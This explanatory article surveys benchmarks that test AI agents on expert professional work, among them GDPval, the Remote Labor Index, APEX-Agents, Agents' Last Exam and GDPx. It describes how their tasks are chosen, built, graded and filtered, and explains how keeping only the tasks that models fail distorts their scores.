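# Benchmarks of expert-level work by AI agents: how they are built, scored, ranked and read

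## What an expert-level agent benchmark is

An expert-level agent benchmark is a standardised test in which an AI system does professional work and a grader scores the result. The work may be a company valuation, a legal memo, an apartment layout or an animated advertisement. The system gets written instructions and supporting files, and uses software to produce a finished product. Developers test each system on many such tasks and publish the results, usually as a ranking.

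The people who build these tests give different reasons for needing them. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, points out that adoption rates and national output register a new technology late, since electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. A direct test of what models can do gives evidence sooner. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from a team led from the University of California, Berkeley, starts from the observation that AI systems had won one contest after another while their economic effect stayed small. It attributes this largely to the contests, which seldom measured the sustained work that people pay for. These explanations lead to different expectations. If technologies simply spread slowly, models can score well on a sound benchmark for years with little effect on the economy.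 If the old tests measured the wrong things, scores on a better one should track economic use more closely.

### The parts of a test

A language model on its own produces text, but to do a job it has to open files, run programs and look at what happened. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It acts through a tool, such as a command line or a mouse pointer, sees the result, and chooses its next action. The software that supplies the tools, the memory and the loop is called the harness, or "scaffold" in many papers. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both coding products, are harnesses. A benchmark always tests the model and harness together. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) ran GPT-5 in two harnesses and got different results.

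The environment is the computer the agent works on, including its files, its applications and any network access the developers allow. In Agents' Last Exam, it is a remote virtual machine with four folders: one for the input files, one for the installed software, one that is the only place the agent may write, and one for the reference files used in scoring, which the agent cannot see. The environments in *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) contain more. Each is a simulated project at a bank, consultancy or law firm, with 166 files on average and working mail, chat, calendar and spreadsheet programs, but no web search.

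A task instance is one runnable case with its own input files and grading reference. Sun and colleagues distinguish it from the workflow, the professional procedure it is based on, because several instances can share a workflow and a grading program and differ only in their data. A benchmark with a thousand instances may therefore cover far fewer than a thousand kinds of job.

The deliverable is the work the agent must hand in. It can be a written message, as in 422 of the 480 tasks in APEX-Agents, or one or more files. Deliverables in *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, include spreadsheets, presentations and memos. Those in the Remote Labor Index include videos, architectural drawings and playable games. The grader scores the deliverable and may be a computer program, a person, or an AI judge, which is a language model that grades another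 model's work.

### Four meanings of "expert-level"

The label "expert-level" can refer to who made the tasks, how hard they are for experts, how long they take experts, or whose work sets the standard. A benchmark can be expert-level in one of these senses but not the others.

Most of these benchmarks count as expert-level because experts wrote their tasks. The professionals who wrote GDPval's tasks had 14 years of experience on average, and the 256 contributors to APEX-Agents had nearly 13. But a task written by an expert isn't necessarily hard. In one APEX-Agents task, the agent only has to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio from a share price in a valuation model and an earnings figure in the annual accounts. Vidgen and colleagues chose that example because it is short, and other tasks with a one-number answer require the agent to update a long chain of intermediate figures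 first.

Exams are more likely than work benchmarks to be difficult for experts. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, people with doctorates score 65%, according to Artificial Analysis. Developers of work benchmarks mostly avoid tasks that experts fail. Mazeika and colleagues admitted a project only if the professional's own deliverable would satisfy a reasonable client, and Vidgen and colleagues had new experts do 96 of their tasks from scratch, partly to check that the tasks could be finished. Developers do, however, look for tasks that are difficult for AI models. Contributors to APEX-Agents tested their draft tasks on leading models and revised them in response. In *GDPx*, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue that it now takes real domain knowledge to write a finance or security task that the best models usually fail and that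 is hard for the right reasons.

Task length is easier to measure. GDPval tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. Remote Labor Index projects take a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5, while APEX-Agents tasks average under two. But length is a poor proxy for expertise. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the public Remote Labor Index projects and attributed their length to the many fiddly details of multimedia work. They also note that two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time can cost more than the benchmark's average project, for which clients paid roughly $600.

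Finally, an expert's finished work can serve as the standard. In GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, graders compare the agent's work with what a professional produced for the same request and judge whether the agent's is as good. The "expert" standard therefore depends on what that particular professional delivered on that occasion and for that fee.

### One task from brief to verdict

The Remote Labor Index is a joint project of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI. It consists mainly of past jobs that freelancers sold to the researchers as work samples. One of its ten public projects concerns a set of wireless earbuds.

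The client wants five short, engaging 3D animations to market a new earbud design. They must show the silicone tips, a stem that comes off so that the wearer can replace the battery, the charging case, and the decal that marks left and right. Those are only four features, so whoever takes the job has to decide what the fifth clip will show. The client supplies five images, which show the earbuds from the front, back and top, the battery swap, and the case, but no 3D file or storyboard. The deliverables are the five clips as MP4 videos and 3D models of the earbuds and case in a standard exchange format such as FBX.

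A human professional did this job, and the resulting clips and models are the reference deliverable. Brand and Burnham put the reported working time at 60 hours, among the longest in the public set. The researchers organized every brief in the benchmark under the same three headings (work description, provided material, deliverables), replaced real company names with invented ones where they had to, and checked that the files were enough to complete the work.

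The agent then attempts the task. In runs published in October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues instructed the agent to read the brief, create only the deliverables described and ask no questions. They also listed the file formats that the graders' viewing software could open. They ran GPT-5 in two harnesses. One was OpenHands, which acts through a command line, and the researchers added tools to it for generating images, speech and video. The other gave the model a remote Linux desktop with mouse, keyboard and screenshots, and limited each session to one hour by default.

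In either harness, the agent must infer the product's 3D shape from flat pictures, build a model of it, animate it, render the frames, and export both the films and the models. The earbuds must also look the same in all five clips. Using a video generator as a shortcut would not produce the 3D models, and nothing in the generator keeps the product's shape constant from one clip to the next. Mazeika and colleagues found inconsistencies between files especially often where agents had relied on such generators.

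Human raters decide whether the result will do. A rater opens the project in a web viewer that can play the videos and display the models, reads the brief, looks at the input images, and studies the professional's version before turning to the agent's. The rater then chooses one of three verdicts:

- the agent's work satisfies the brief less well than the professional's, or is so much worse in quality that a reasonable client would reject it;
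- it satisfies the brief as well, and a reasonable client would accept it;
- it does so and is also better overall.

Raters judge the agent's work against the professional's version, and they excuse a small flaw or inessential omission if the professional's version has the same one. They write a justification, spend at most about twenty minutes, and may stop as soon as they find a defect that makes the work unusable. The majority verdict of three raters decides the result, and either of the two favourable verdicts counts as a success. The paper includes GPT-5's earbuds among its examples of failed projects.

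Mazeika and colleagues tried project-by-project checklists early on, which would have been cheaper, but gave them up because poor work could pass. For example, a checklist could confirm that five MP4 files exist and that the tips, battery, case and decal all appear in them, even if no company would put the clips in an advertisement.

The failed earbuds are evidence about GPT-5 with a particular set of tools in 2025. Brand and Burnham suspected that the short time limit and sparse software of those early runs had held the models back. The developers have since changed the set-up. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes agents that work for up to 24 hours on a desktop with more than thirty professional applications, including the 3D program Blender. Unlike those limits, the ban on questions is part of the test itself. A freelancer unsure what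 the fifth clip should show could ask the client.

### From exam questions to projects

Tests of expert knowledge in language models began as exams. MMLU, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. As models improved, researchers wrote harder questions. In 2023, David Rein and colleagues released GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that skilled non-experts mostly get wrong, even with web access. Humanity's Last Exam, released in 2025 with 2,500 expert-vetted questions, was intended as the final closed-ended academic exam. The name Agents' Last Exam recalls it, and Sun and colleagues use "last" to mean both the threshold of professional competence and the edge of what current systems can do.

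An exam of this sort is easy to mark because it comes with an answer key, but it doesn't show whether a model can use what it knows. In 2023 researchers therefore began to place models in environments where they had to act. Carlos Jimenez and colleagues built SWE-bench from real problem reports in open-source software, which the agent resolves by changing the code. WebArena, by Shuyan Zhou and colleagues, is a set of realistic websites for an agent to navigate, and GAIA, by Grégoire Mialon and colleagues, tests general-purpose assistants. In 2024 Tianbao Xie and colleagues added OSWorld, with open-ended tasks on real computer desktops. These tests showed that the agent loop could be measured. Most covered either a single trade, usually programming, or basic computer use common to many trades.

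Benchmarks began to include tasks on the scale of a professional assignment in September 2025. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) introduced GDPval on the 25th. In the same month Mercor, which runs a marketplace for professional talent, released the first version of its own index. *The AI Productivity Index* (2025) describes an extended version, made up of realistic prompts from four professions. The Remote Labor Index followed in October. In January 2026 Mercor moved from prompts to simulated offices with APEX-Agents. Agents' Last Exam and AA-Briefcase came out in June. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) explains that the benchmark's tasks build on one another within a multi-week project and that the evidence is scattered across thousands of emails and chat messages.

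GDPx, the newest of the group, was partly a response to GDPval. Kan and colleagues object that OpenAI designed GDPval when agents were barely "a thing", which they say makes it inadequate for current models. That overstates how new agents were, since SWE-bench and WebArena were already two years old and OpenAI's own models had web search and a code interpreter when they were tested on GDPval. The criticism is stronger when applied to the task design. Patwardhan and colleagues themselves list as a limitation that each GDPval prompt supplies the full context, whereas people at work often have to find out what the task is. Kan's team also rejects choosing occupations by their share of the economy, and Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) extend that objection to Agents' Last Exam in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*.

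The six benchmarks compare as follows, in order of release.

| Benchmark | Developer | Released | Tasks | Kind of work | Method of grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | OpenAI | September 2025 | 1,320 (220 public) | Computer-based tasks from 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | Experts compare unlabelled deliverables from models and a human professional |
| Remote Labor Index | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | October 2025 | 240 (10 public) | Freelance projects, largely design, video, 3D, audio and architecture | Human raters compare the deliverable with a professional's |
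| APEX-Agents | Mercor | January 2026 | 480 (all public) | Investment banking, management consulting, corporate law | AI judge checks the output against an expert-written list of criteria |
| Agents' Last Exam | Team led from UC Berkeley | June 2026 | 1,490 instances at launch (150 public; 323 awaiting final checks) | Software-based workflows in 55 fields | Automated checks against hidden reference files and written criteria |
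| AA-Briefcase | Artificial Analysis | June 2026 | 91 (all private) | Four multi-week projects in data science, product management, banking operations and industrial strategy | Pass-or-fail criteria, plus comparison with other models' submissions |
| GDPx | SemiAnalysis, with 14 data partners | November 2026 | 206 | Eleven fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology, finance and law | Percentage score, overall and by field |

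## How the work is chosen and turned into tasks

In autumn 2025, two teams asked nearly the same question: how often is an AI system's work at least as good as a professional's? On GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues found that the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues found that the best agent they tested, a commercial product called Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Differences in models, tools and raters explain some of the gap, but the work also differed. GDPval asked mostly for research and writing, while the Remote Labor Index asked largely for video, 3D models and drawings. Readers therefore need to know how the tasks were chosen before they treat such a score as a fact about a profession or the economy.

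### Lists of work to draw from

Developers have no complete list of professional work from which to pick tasks at random, so each team uses a substitute as its sampling frame, the statistical term for the list from which a sample is drawn. Work missing from the frame cannot enter the benchmark later, however carefully experts write the tasks.

To build GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024: professional services, healthcare, finance, manufacturing, government, information, real estate, retail trade and wholesale trade. Within each sector they looked for the five occupations with the largest total wage bill, counting only those that people do mostly on a computer. The wage bill depends on both how much an occupation pays and how many people it employs.

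To decide which occupations are digital, GDPval used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each job. GPT-4o labelled each task as digital or not. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of it, with each task weighted by its relevance, importance and frequency. For example, a job with ten equally weighted tasks qualifies if six of them are digital. GDPval leaves out the other four because it contains only computer work, so the score for that occupation doesn't cover them.

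This procedure gave 44 occupations whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. In a later version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues explain that their budget did not cover every industry or occupation, so they began with the largest. Each occupation has about 30 tasks in the full set and five in the public set, however many people it employs, so larger occupations do not count for more than smaller ones.

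GDPval also says that it covers the majority of O*NET's work activities for these occupations. This is true of general work activities, since the 220 public tasks touch 26 of 41 (63%), but they touch only 208 of the 1,470 more specific O*NET tasks (14%). Mazeika and colleagues considered O*NET for the Remote Labor Index and rejected it, partly because its categories are too broad. Even its "detailed" activities include entries like "Read materials to determine needed actions", which nearly any office job involves.

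The researchers started with the 64 job categories of Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and removed those that didn't suit a standardised test. They excluded physical work and work that requires a team or conversation with a client. They also excluded search-engine optimisation, because its results take time to appear, and desktop applications, because raters could not open them in a web viewer. This left 43 categories according to the paper's main text and 45 according to its appendix. The projects that survived later reviews come from 23 categories.

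Mazeika's team argue that their mix of projects is far closer to real freelance work than that of earlier benchmarks. They have good evidence on project length, because the average time matched that of 275 completed jobs from a random sample of 60 freelancers. Their evidence on the kind of work is weaker. They estimated what Upwork's freelancers do by having a language model classify the names of the site's categories, so a rare category counted as much as a common one. They acknowledge that actual jobs lean more towards software than in this estimate.

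Agents' Last Exam also uses O*NET, but does not rank work by economic size. Sun and colleagues started with all 1,016 occupations in the database. They used a small language model, GPT-4o mini, to select those whose main products are made on a computer, require expertise and can be checked objectively. After they merged variants of the same job, 117 occupational codes remained. They grouped these into 51 subdomains by field, method and product, then added four for kinds of digital work too new for the official classification. The 55 subdomains fall into 13 broader domains.

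APEX-Agents covers a much narrower range of work, in three professions. Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 financial analysts, management consultants and lawyers about how they spend their time. Core professional activities took up 47% of it. The rest went on meetings, communication, administration, learning and what the respondents considered unproductive time. The researchers sorted the core activities into 18 categories and gave the results to the task writers. The benchmark therefore mainly represents about half of the working week in these professions.

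### Broad coverage or expected revenue

Kan and colleagues base their objection to sampling by share of the economy on a forecast: the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a few sectors where the most capable models pay for themselves many times over, and not from the economy at large. If so, they argue, anyone who wants to track the progress of leading models should test them in those sectors. For GDPx they chose eleven domains:

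- chip design, hardware design and materials science
- software engineering and cybersecurity
- biology
- finance, quantitative trading and law
- recursive self-improvement (AI systems doing AI research) and alignment (making AI systems behave as intended)

They left out government, real estate and insurance on purpose. Government and real estate are two of GDPval's nine sectors.

This argument is reasonable for the purpose Kan's team have in mind. A sector's share of GDP indicates how much work there is in it, not how much a better model would improve that work. A test made up mainly of work that all recent models do well can't distinguish between them. But the choice of domains depends on a forecast of where revenue will come from, and if it comes from insurance claims or public administration, GDPx would miss it. A high GDPx score is also weak evidence that a model will be useful to an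 employer in one of the omitted industries.

Part of the case for broad coverage is that benchmarks affect research. Sun and colleagues observe that progress in a field tends to speed up once it has a widely used test with checkable answers, as computer vision did with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If they are right, a forecast like Kan's could be partly self-fulfilling, because developers would improve their models in the fields that have benchmarks, and revenue would follow in those fields.

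To estimate how much existing tests leave out, Sun's team also mapped 16 earlier benchmarks onto their 55 subdomains and found that 13 subdomains had no tasks in any of them. GDPval covered 16 subdomains and the Remote Labor Index 14. These figures deserve some caution, because the team drew the map themselves and used a language model to help place the other benchmarks on it. Agents' Last Exam has full coverage because of how the team built it, and the Remote Labor Index would look better on a map of Upwork's categories.

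Their test results are a stronger reason to cover many fields. In June 2026 they averaged the scores of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 over several harnesses. Both models averaged roughly 55% to 85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, but below 25% in education. A benchmark limited to a few technical fields could not have revealed that difference.

Covering more fields leaves fewer tasks for each, though. The 150 public instances cover 55 subdomains, an average of fewer than three each, which is too few to judge an agent in any one of them. GDPx has 206 tasks for eleven domains, or about 19 each.

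### From an expert's project to a runnable task

Once a team has its list, it needs to find people who do the work and turn what they supply into tasks that an agent can attempt and a grader can score. Sun and colleagues describe this process in the most detail for Agents' Last Exam, where each task passes through five gates.

The first is expert sourcing, in which an advisory committee helps the team recruit specialists who use complex software daily. The team also writes a description of how work moves through each subdomain. For example, in manufacturing, a planner chooses the machines, a programmer generates the path of the cutting tool, and a quality engineer writes the inspection plan. The team uses these descriptions to organise possible tasks and to check that a proposed task has realistic inputs and a deliverable that practitioners would recognise.

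Experts then upload past projects, typically ones that took them days or weeks, through a website. AI tools on the site help them refine each proposal until it has five parts: a description, the input files, the software, the expected deliverable and a way to evaluate it. Some proposals also draw on public papers, datasets or standards. Each task has to match professional practice and be a complete piece of work, not a single operation. For example, applying a colour filter to a video is too little, but moving a running cheetah from one video into another is enough because the editor has to track the animal, cut it out, place it in the new scene and match the colours.

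The deliverable must also be checkable, which changes what the benchmark measures. Sun's team give "Design an RPG game with monsters" as an example of a bad task, because there is no objective way to tell a right answer from a wrong one. Their better version asks the agent to reproduce an existing game in a named program, so that a script can compare the maps, characters and events with the original. This version is easier to score, but the agent no longer designs anything. Other creative tasks in the benchmark also require imitation, such as copying the movements in a reference video or matching a reference frame. The client who wanted five earbud clips and named four features was asking for a kind of judgement that this requirement tends to exclude.

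At the third gate, first-pass review, reviewers rate each proposal on a scale like an academic conference's, from major revision to strong accept. A proposal that needs revision goes back to the expert.

Engineers then implement the accepted proposals. They set up the software, load the files, write the scoring code and do a trial run. If they find a missing file or a gap in the logic, the system emails the expert.

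In the final check, a committee of experts examines whether the reference output is correct, whether the instructions contain enough information, and whether the scoring is too strict or too lenient. The right level of strictness can be hard to set. In one machining task, most of the score depends on how much of the finished surface lies within 0.3 millimetres of the reference, a limit that could fail a usable part if it were much tighter or pass a bad part if it were looser.

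At launch, 1,167 of the 1,490 instances had passed all five gates, and the other 323 were still awaiting the final check. The 1,167 were split into 150 public and 1,017 private instances to limit leaks.

The number of different jobs these instances represent is less clear. A chart in the paper divides the 1,490 instances into 960 that outside experts submitted and 530 that the team commissioned. The conclusion and the appendix, however, explicitly give 960 as the number of workflows, and a single workflow can have many instances (the machining one has 18). Both counts could be 960 by coincidence, but more likely one of them is a mistake. The chart's figures add up to the right total only if 960 counts instances. The total of 1,490 instances is therefore safe to cite, but the number of workflows remains uncertain. The 530 commissioned tasks also seem at odds with the paper's claim that every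 task comes from a real, completed project.

### Past projects and invented ones

The Remote Labor Index comes closest to a sample of work that somebody wanted and paid for. Mazeika and colleagues hired 358 freelancers, who on average had completed 89 Upwork jobs and worked more than 2,300 hours. They collected 550 projects from the freelancers and kept fewer than half. They then added a few dozen from custom commissions and from creators whose work they had found online, for a final set of 240.

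Buying finished work is cheap. The freelancers received $15 to $200 per project, with an average of $41, for work that had originally cost an average of $633. At $41 each, all 550 projects would have cost about $22,500. The 240 projects in the final set had an original value of almost $144,000.

Another advantage of past projects is that they were made to satisfy a client, not to defeat a language model. But they are not a random sample of freelance work. Freelancers chose which samples to offer and could sell only those they had the rights to. Most legal categories dropped out because the files contained personal information. The agent also works only from the brief and files the freelancer supplies, and can't have the conversations that went on during the original job. In some projects the professional had delivered extra features that the researchers left out of the brief, and raters received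 notes telling them to ignore those features.

GDPval's tasks are adapted from work that experts had done in their own jobs. Patwardhan and colleagues required these experts to have at least four years of experience in the occupation and to go through an interview, a background check, training and a quiz. They accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. The experts wrote both the request and the deliverable for each task. A language model then flagged drafts that seemed to belong to another occupation, lacked files or looked like five minutes' work. The experts could ignore these flags.

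Human review followed in at least three stages. A generalist checked the draft against the project's rules. Someone from the same occupation judged whether the task was typical and whether a colleague could complete it from the material provided. A third reviewer then worked with the task writer until the task met the standard. Tasks received five human reviews on average. Experts rated the full set an average of 4.43 out of 5 for how well it represented their occupations. This is encouraging but not independent evidence, because the reviewers came mostly from the same pool as the task writers. The paper says only that experts were "well compensated", and Sun and colleagues give no pay rate for theirs.

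For APEX-Agents, Vidgen and colleagues had professionals create the setting for the tasks. The professionals formed teams, took roles such as partner or associate, and spent five to ten days on a project, with one of them playing the customer. They emailed each other, did research and produced spreadsheets, reports and slides. The files from each project became a "world", and experts then wrote between 8 and 20 tasks for it. In 22 of the 33 worlds, every company is fictional.

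Invented tasks avoid the privacy problem that kept most legal work out of the Remote Labor Index. A third of the APEX-Agents tasks are corporate law, and Mercor could publish all of them with their files. The drawback is that no client ever needed the answers. The task writers chose the questions, and they had reason to prefer ones with short answers that are easy to check. Most of the tasks do require a message rather than a file.

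Invented tasks can also contain mistakes that a real client would have noticed. When new experts worked through 96 of the APEX-Agents tasks, Vidgen's team found a minor problem with the instructions, grading criteria or metadata in 10% of them. At that rate, about 38 of the other 384 tasks would have had such a problem. The team says it applied the fixes to the rest of the dataset, but the paper reports no second check.

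SemiAnalysis obtained its tasks from other companies. According to the GDPx site by Kan and colleagues, three firms supplied the chip design tasks and two supplied the materials science tasks, while each of the other nine domains had a single supplier. A model's law score on GDPx therefore depends on one supplier's idea of legal work.

### Choosing tasks because models fail them

Developers have good reason to want difficult tasks, because a task that every model solves doesn't help rank the models, and attempts are expensive. A single run on Agents' Last Exam costs $3 to $10 on average. How developers find difficult tasks matters for interpreting the scores.

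Mazeika and colleagues left out Content Writing and related categories because AI systems could already complete many such projects. They did not test individual projects from other categories and discard the ones that models solved. Because the excluded categories contained some of the easiest work for a language model, their 2.5% is not an estimate for all freelance work.

The contributors to APEX-Agents went further and adjusted individual drafts. According to Vidgen and colleagues, they could test the drafts on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Kan and colleagues say the aim for GDPx was tasks that the best models solve less than 20% of the time.

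A simple example shows how much such a filter can affect a model's score. Suppose experts write 100 draft tasks, and a model solves half of them 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Its expected score on the full set is 50%. The developers then run the model once on each draft and keep only the drafts it fails.

| Type of draft | Drafts written | Expected to fail once and stay | Expected to be solved on a fresh run |
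|---|---|---|---|
| Solved 90% of the time | 50 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Solved 10% of the time | 50 | 45 | 4.5 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 9, or 18% |

The model's expected score has dropped from 50% to 18%, although neither the model nor any task has changed. If the developers kept only drafts that the model failed twice, it would drop to about 11%. The score stays above zero because the model failed a few easy drafts by bad luck and will probably solve them next time. If the developers used the first run as a baseline, the model would seem to improve from 0% to 18% even though it hadn't changed.

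In general, if *m* is the model's average success rate on the drafts and *v* is the variance of that rate across drafts, the expected score after one round of filtering is *m* − *v*/(1 − *m*). In the example, *m* is 0.5 and *v* is 0.16, so the expected score is 0.18. If the model had the same 50% chance on every draft, *v* would be zero and filtering would not change the expected score. The drop is large when some drafts are reliably easy for the model and others reliably hard.

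Filtering can also distort a ranking. A second model might average 50% on the same 100 drafts, with scores on individual drafts that are unrelated to the first model's. Its expected score on the 50 surviving tasks would still be 50%, so the model that the developers used as a filter would appear far worse, even though the two were equally good on the original drafts. Real models share many weaknesses, so the actual distortion should be smaller.

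The first APEX-Agents results, from January 2026, fit this pattern. The three models available to contributors scored between 18.3% and 18.4%. Two models scored higher, Gemini 3 Flash at 24.0% and GPT-5.2 at 23.0%, and neither was available to contributors. Filtering could explain this, but so could other differences between the models. GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Flash used about eight times as many tokens (units of text) as Gemini 3 Pro. Grok 4 was also unavailable to contributors, but it scored only 15.2%. The contributors revised their drafts, whereas the example discards them, so some tasks may have become harder for every model.

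A more serious problem is that models also fail broken tasks, so keeping only the tasks a model fails raises the share that are broken. Suppose 5 drafts in 100 are impossible, and a model has a 50% chance of solving each of the rest. After one round of filtering, the impossible ones make up about 9.5% of the set, almost twice their original share. Kan and colleagues say many popular benchmarks include unfair tasks. The best protection is to have a new expert attempt each task from the same materials, as Vidgen's team did for a fifth of its tasks.

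Agents' Last Exam has a subtler version of the same issue. Sun and colleagues divide its public tasks into three tiers and describe the hardest as workflows on which most agents have a pass rate of zero. They report in the abstract that the average full pass rate on this tier is below 1%. If they used agents' results to sort the tasks, as the description suggests, a very low rate was almost guaranteed. In June 2026 their strongest configuration, GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness, earned full credit on 38.1% of the easiest tier, 22.7% of the middle one and none of the hardest. The public set also contains all of the hardest tier, while the private pool has a larger share of easier tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 had a higher pass rate on the full pool than on the public set.

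Tasks that are difficult for one generation of models may not stay difficult. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, an undated page, lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5% on version 1.1 of APEX-Agents. The top score on the original version was 24.0% in January 2026, though the change of version makes the size of the increase uncertain. Tasks can also be too difficult to distinguish between models. In early November 2026, nearly every model scored exactly zero on GDPx's finance and law tasks.

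## The kinds of task and what makes them hard

The zeros on GDPx's finance and law tasks show that the work was too hard for the models of early November 2026, but not why. An agent can fail a legal assignment because it doesn't know the law, opened the wrong contract in a folder of two hundred files, or missed something the client needed but hadn't asked for. Developers have built several kinds of task, and each tends to expose different weaknesses.

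### Office documents and analysis

In many benchmark tasks, the agent must produce a figure, memo or spreadsheet using information from other documents. Brand and Burnham describe an APEX-Agents task about a company that may convert into a real estate investment trust, a property company that pays out most of its income and in return is largely exempt from corporate tax. The agent has to calculate what the payments to shareholders would be worth today by forecasting each year's payment and discounting the later ones. At a rate of 10%, for example, $110 due in a year is worth $100 now.

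Any trainee analyst knows this calculation, but the agent also has to find the right inputs. The file system contains documents about unrelated companies, and the benchmark's contributors deliberately left duplicates and half-finished projects in it. An agent that takes a figure from the wrong file can still produce a plausible answer. Brand and Burnham think the mess probably adds realism, though they can't say how closely it resembles a real company's files.

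Scores on this benchmark have risen quickly. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, an undated page that covers models released up to September 2026, lists the best agents in each profession. The table compares their scores with the January results from Vidgen and colleagues.

| Profession | Average criteria per task | Best full pass rate, January 2026 | Best mean score, about September 2026 |
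|---|---|---|---|
| Investment banking | 2.93 | 27.3% | 55.7% |
| Management consulting | 4.68 | 22.7% | 67.3% |
| Corporate law | 4.57 | 25.9% | 67.9% |

The improvement is smaller than it looks, because Mercor now ranks agents by mean score, which gives partial credit. In January, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest full pass rate, at 24.0%, but its mean score was 39.5%. The change of measure may also explain why banking went from the best results to the worst. Many banking tasks require a single number, so an agent that gets it wrong scores zero, whereas a legal memo that meets four of five criteria scores 80%. The newer version, *APEX-Agents 1.1*, has 240 tasks, half the original number.

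### Desktop software

In APEX-Agents, the agent reaches its files through purpose-built tools, but much of the software people use at work offers only a screen with buttons and forms. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, tests whether agents can operate such software in 108 tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours.

In one task, the agent submits an expense claim. It reads the reimbursement policy to find the account codes and upload rules, then fills in an old-fashioned web portal. The receipts and tickets are in an email account, and the card charges are in an online bank. The portal requires personal details that the instructions don't give, so the agent has to find them in an earlier expense report. While it is working, a new email arrives that changes the claim. The records also contain an inconsistency that only the employee can resolve, and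 the agent should ask about it before submitting the claim. A language model plays the employee and answers from a fixed set of facts, whereas agents can't ask questions in the Remote Labor Index.

In June 2026 the best configuration, which used Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a mean score of 54.8%. The same model scored 83.5% on a version of the original OSWorld, whose tasks take people about two minutes. Anthropic has since released several stronger models, so the 20.6% reflects the state of the art only as of mid-2026.

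### Terminal and research work

Programmers and many scientists work through a terminal, where they type commands and read the results. This suits language models because the commands and results are text. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes two current tests of this kind. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks in fields from security to hardware, and an agent passes a task if its work passes a set of automated tests. FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 tasks that involve changes to real open-source projects, and the standard is whether a maintainer would accept the change. Working code can still fail this standard, for example because nobody else could maintain it. A change scores zero if it fails any check that the developers have marked as blocking.

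*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 46 longer tasks, many of them built around software that the team broke on purpose. In one, the agent has to repair a program that lets a robot map its surroundings while tracking its own position. The agent can see some simple checks, but most of the credit depends on hidden inputs in which the team has renamed fields, removed values, added noise or added an extra layer of compression. A repair that works only on the visible examples therefore earns little credit.

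In results dated 14 October 2026, the best model, Grok 4.5, earned at least 95% of the credit on 28.3% of tasks and full credit on 19.6%. The 17 models tested did not include OpenAI's GPT-6 or any model from Anthropic, so better scores may already have been possible. Near-misses were common. Across all models, 90 runs earned between 75% and 95% of the credit, and only 50 did better. Some agents also ran out of time, with MiniMax M3's runs averaging 90.0 minutes against a limit of 90.

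Research benchmarks use much the same set-up. The early ones focused on AI research. RE-Bench, which the nonprofit evaluator METR released in 2024, consists of open-ended machine-learning engineering problems, and PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published machine-learning papers. Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 covers other fields with 70 expert-written workflows from the life, physical, earth, mathematical and engineering sciences. Artificial Analysis scores each workflow with automated tests specific to it.

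Some research work is simply laborious. One task in Agents' Last Exam supplies nine chest X-rays. On each X-ray, two human readers have each drawn a box around a suspected area of collapsed lung. The agent has to open every image in a medical viewer, choose the better box and record its decisions in three tables. In a run that Sun and colleagues describe, the agent delivered all three tables but scored 0.33 out of 1. It had examined only a few images in detail and decided the rest from the boxes' coordinates and rules of thumb.

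### Work that builds on earlier work

Most professional assignments belong to a longer project, and AA-Briefcase imitates this by giving the agent up to five tasks in each week of a project. The agent may have to produce a financial model one week and a board presentation another, and must find the evidence in a shared archive. Together, the projects' archives contain nearly 2,000 files, more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 chat messages, and some of these sources contradict each other.

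However, only the materials carry over from week to week. Artificial Analysis runs each task separately, and the agent doesn't see its earlier submissions. Unlike a human analyst, it doesn't have to defend or correct in the fifth week a bad assumption it made in the first.

The tasks are still hard to complete in full. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 passed the largest share of checks but passed every check on only 3% of tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model passed more than half the checks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 now leads Artificial Analysis's ranking, which includes models released in November 2026, with an Elo rating of 1811. This rating compares models with one another, so it doesn't measure how far the 3% has risen.

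*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) was designed to test what AA-Briefcase leaves out. Each of its 120 tasks is a series of five assignments in the same job, and an agent must pass one assignment to unlock the next. The agent keeps its notes and saved procedures between assignments. Five kinds of knowledge can carry over: how to use the tools, data from earlier assignments, strategies that worked, the user's preferences, and the rules of the profession. For example, an agent that arranges meetings can reuse what it has learned about when the participants like to meet.

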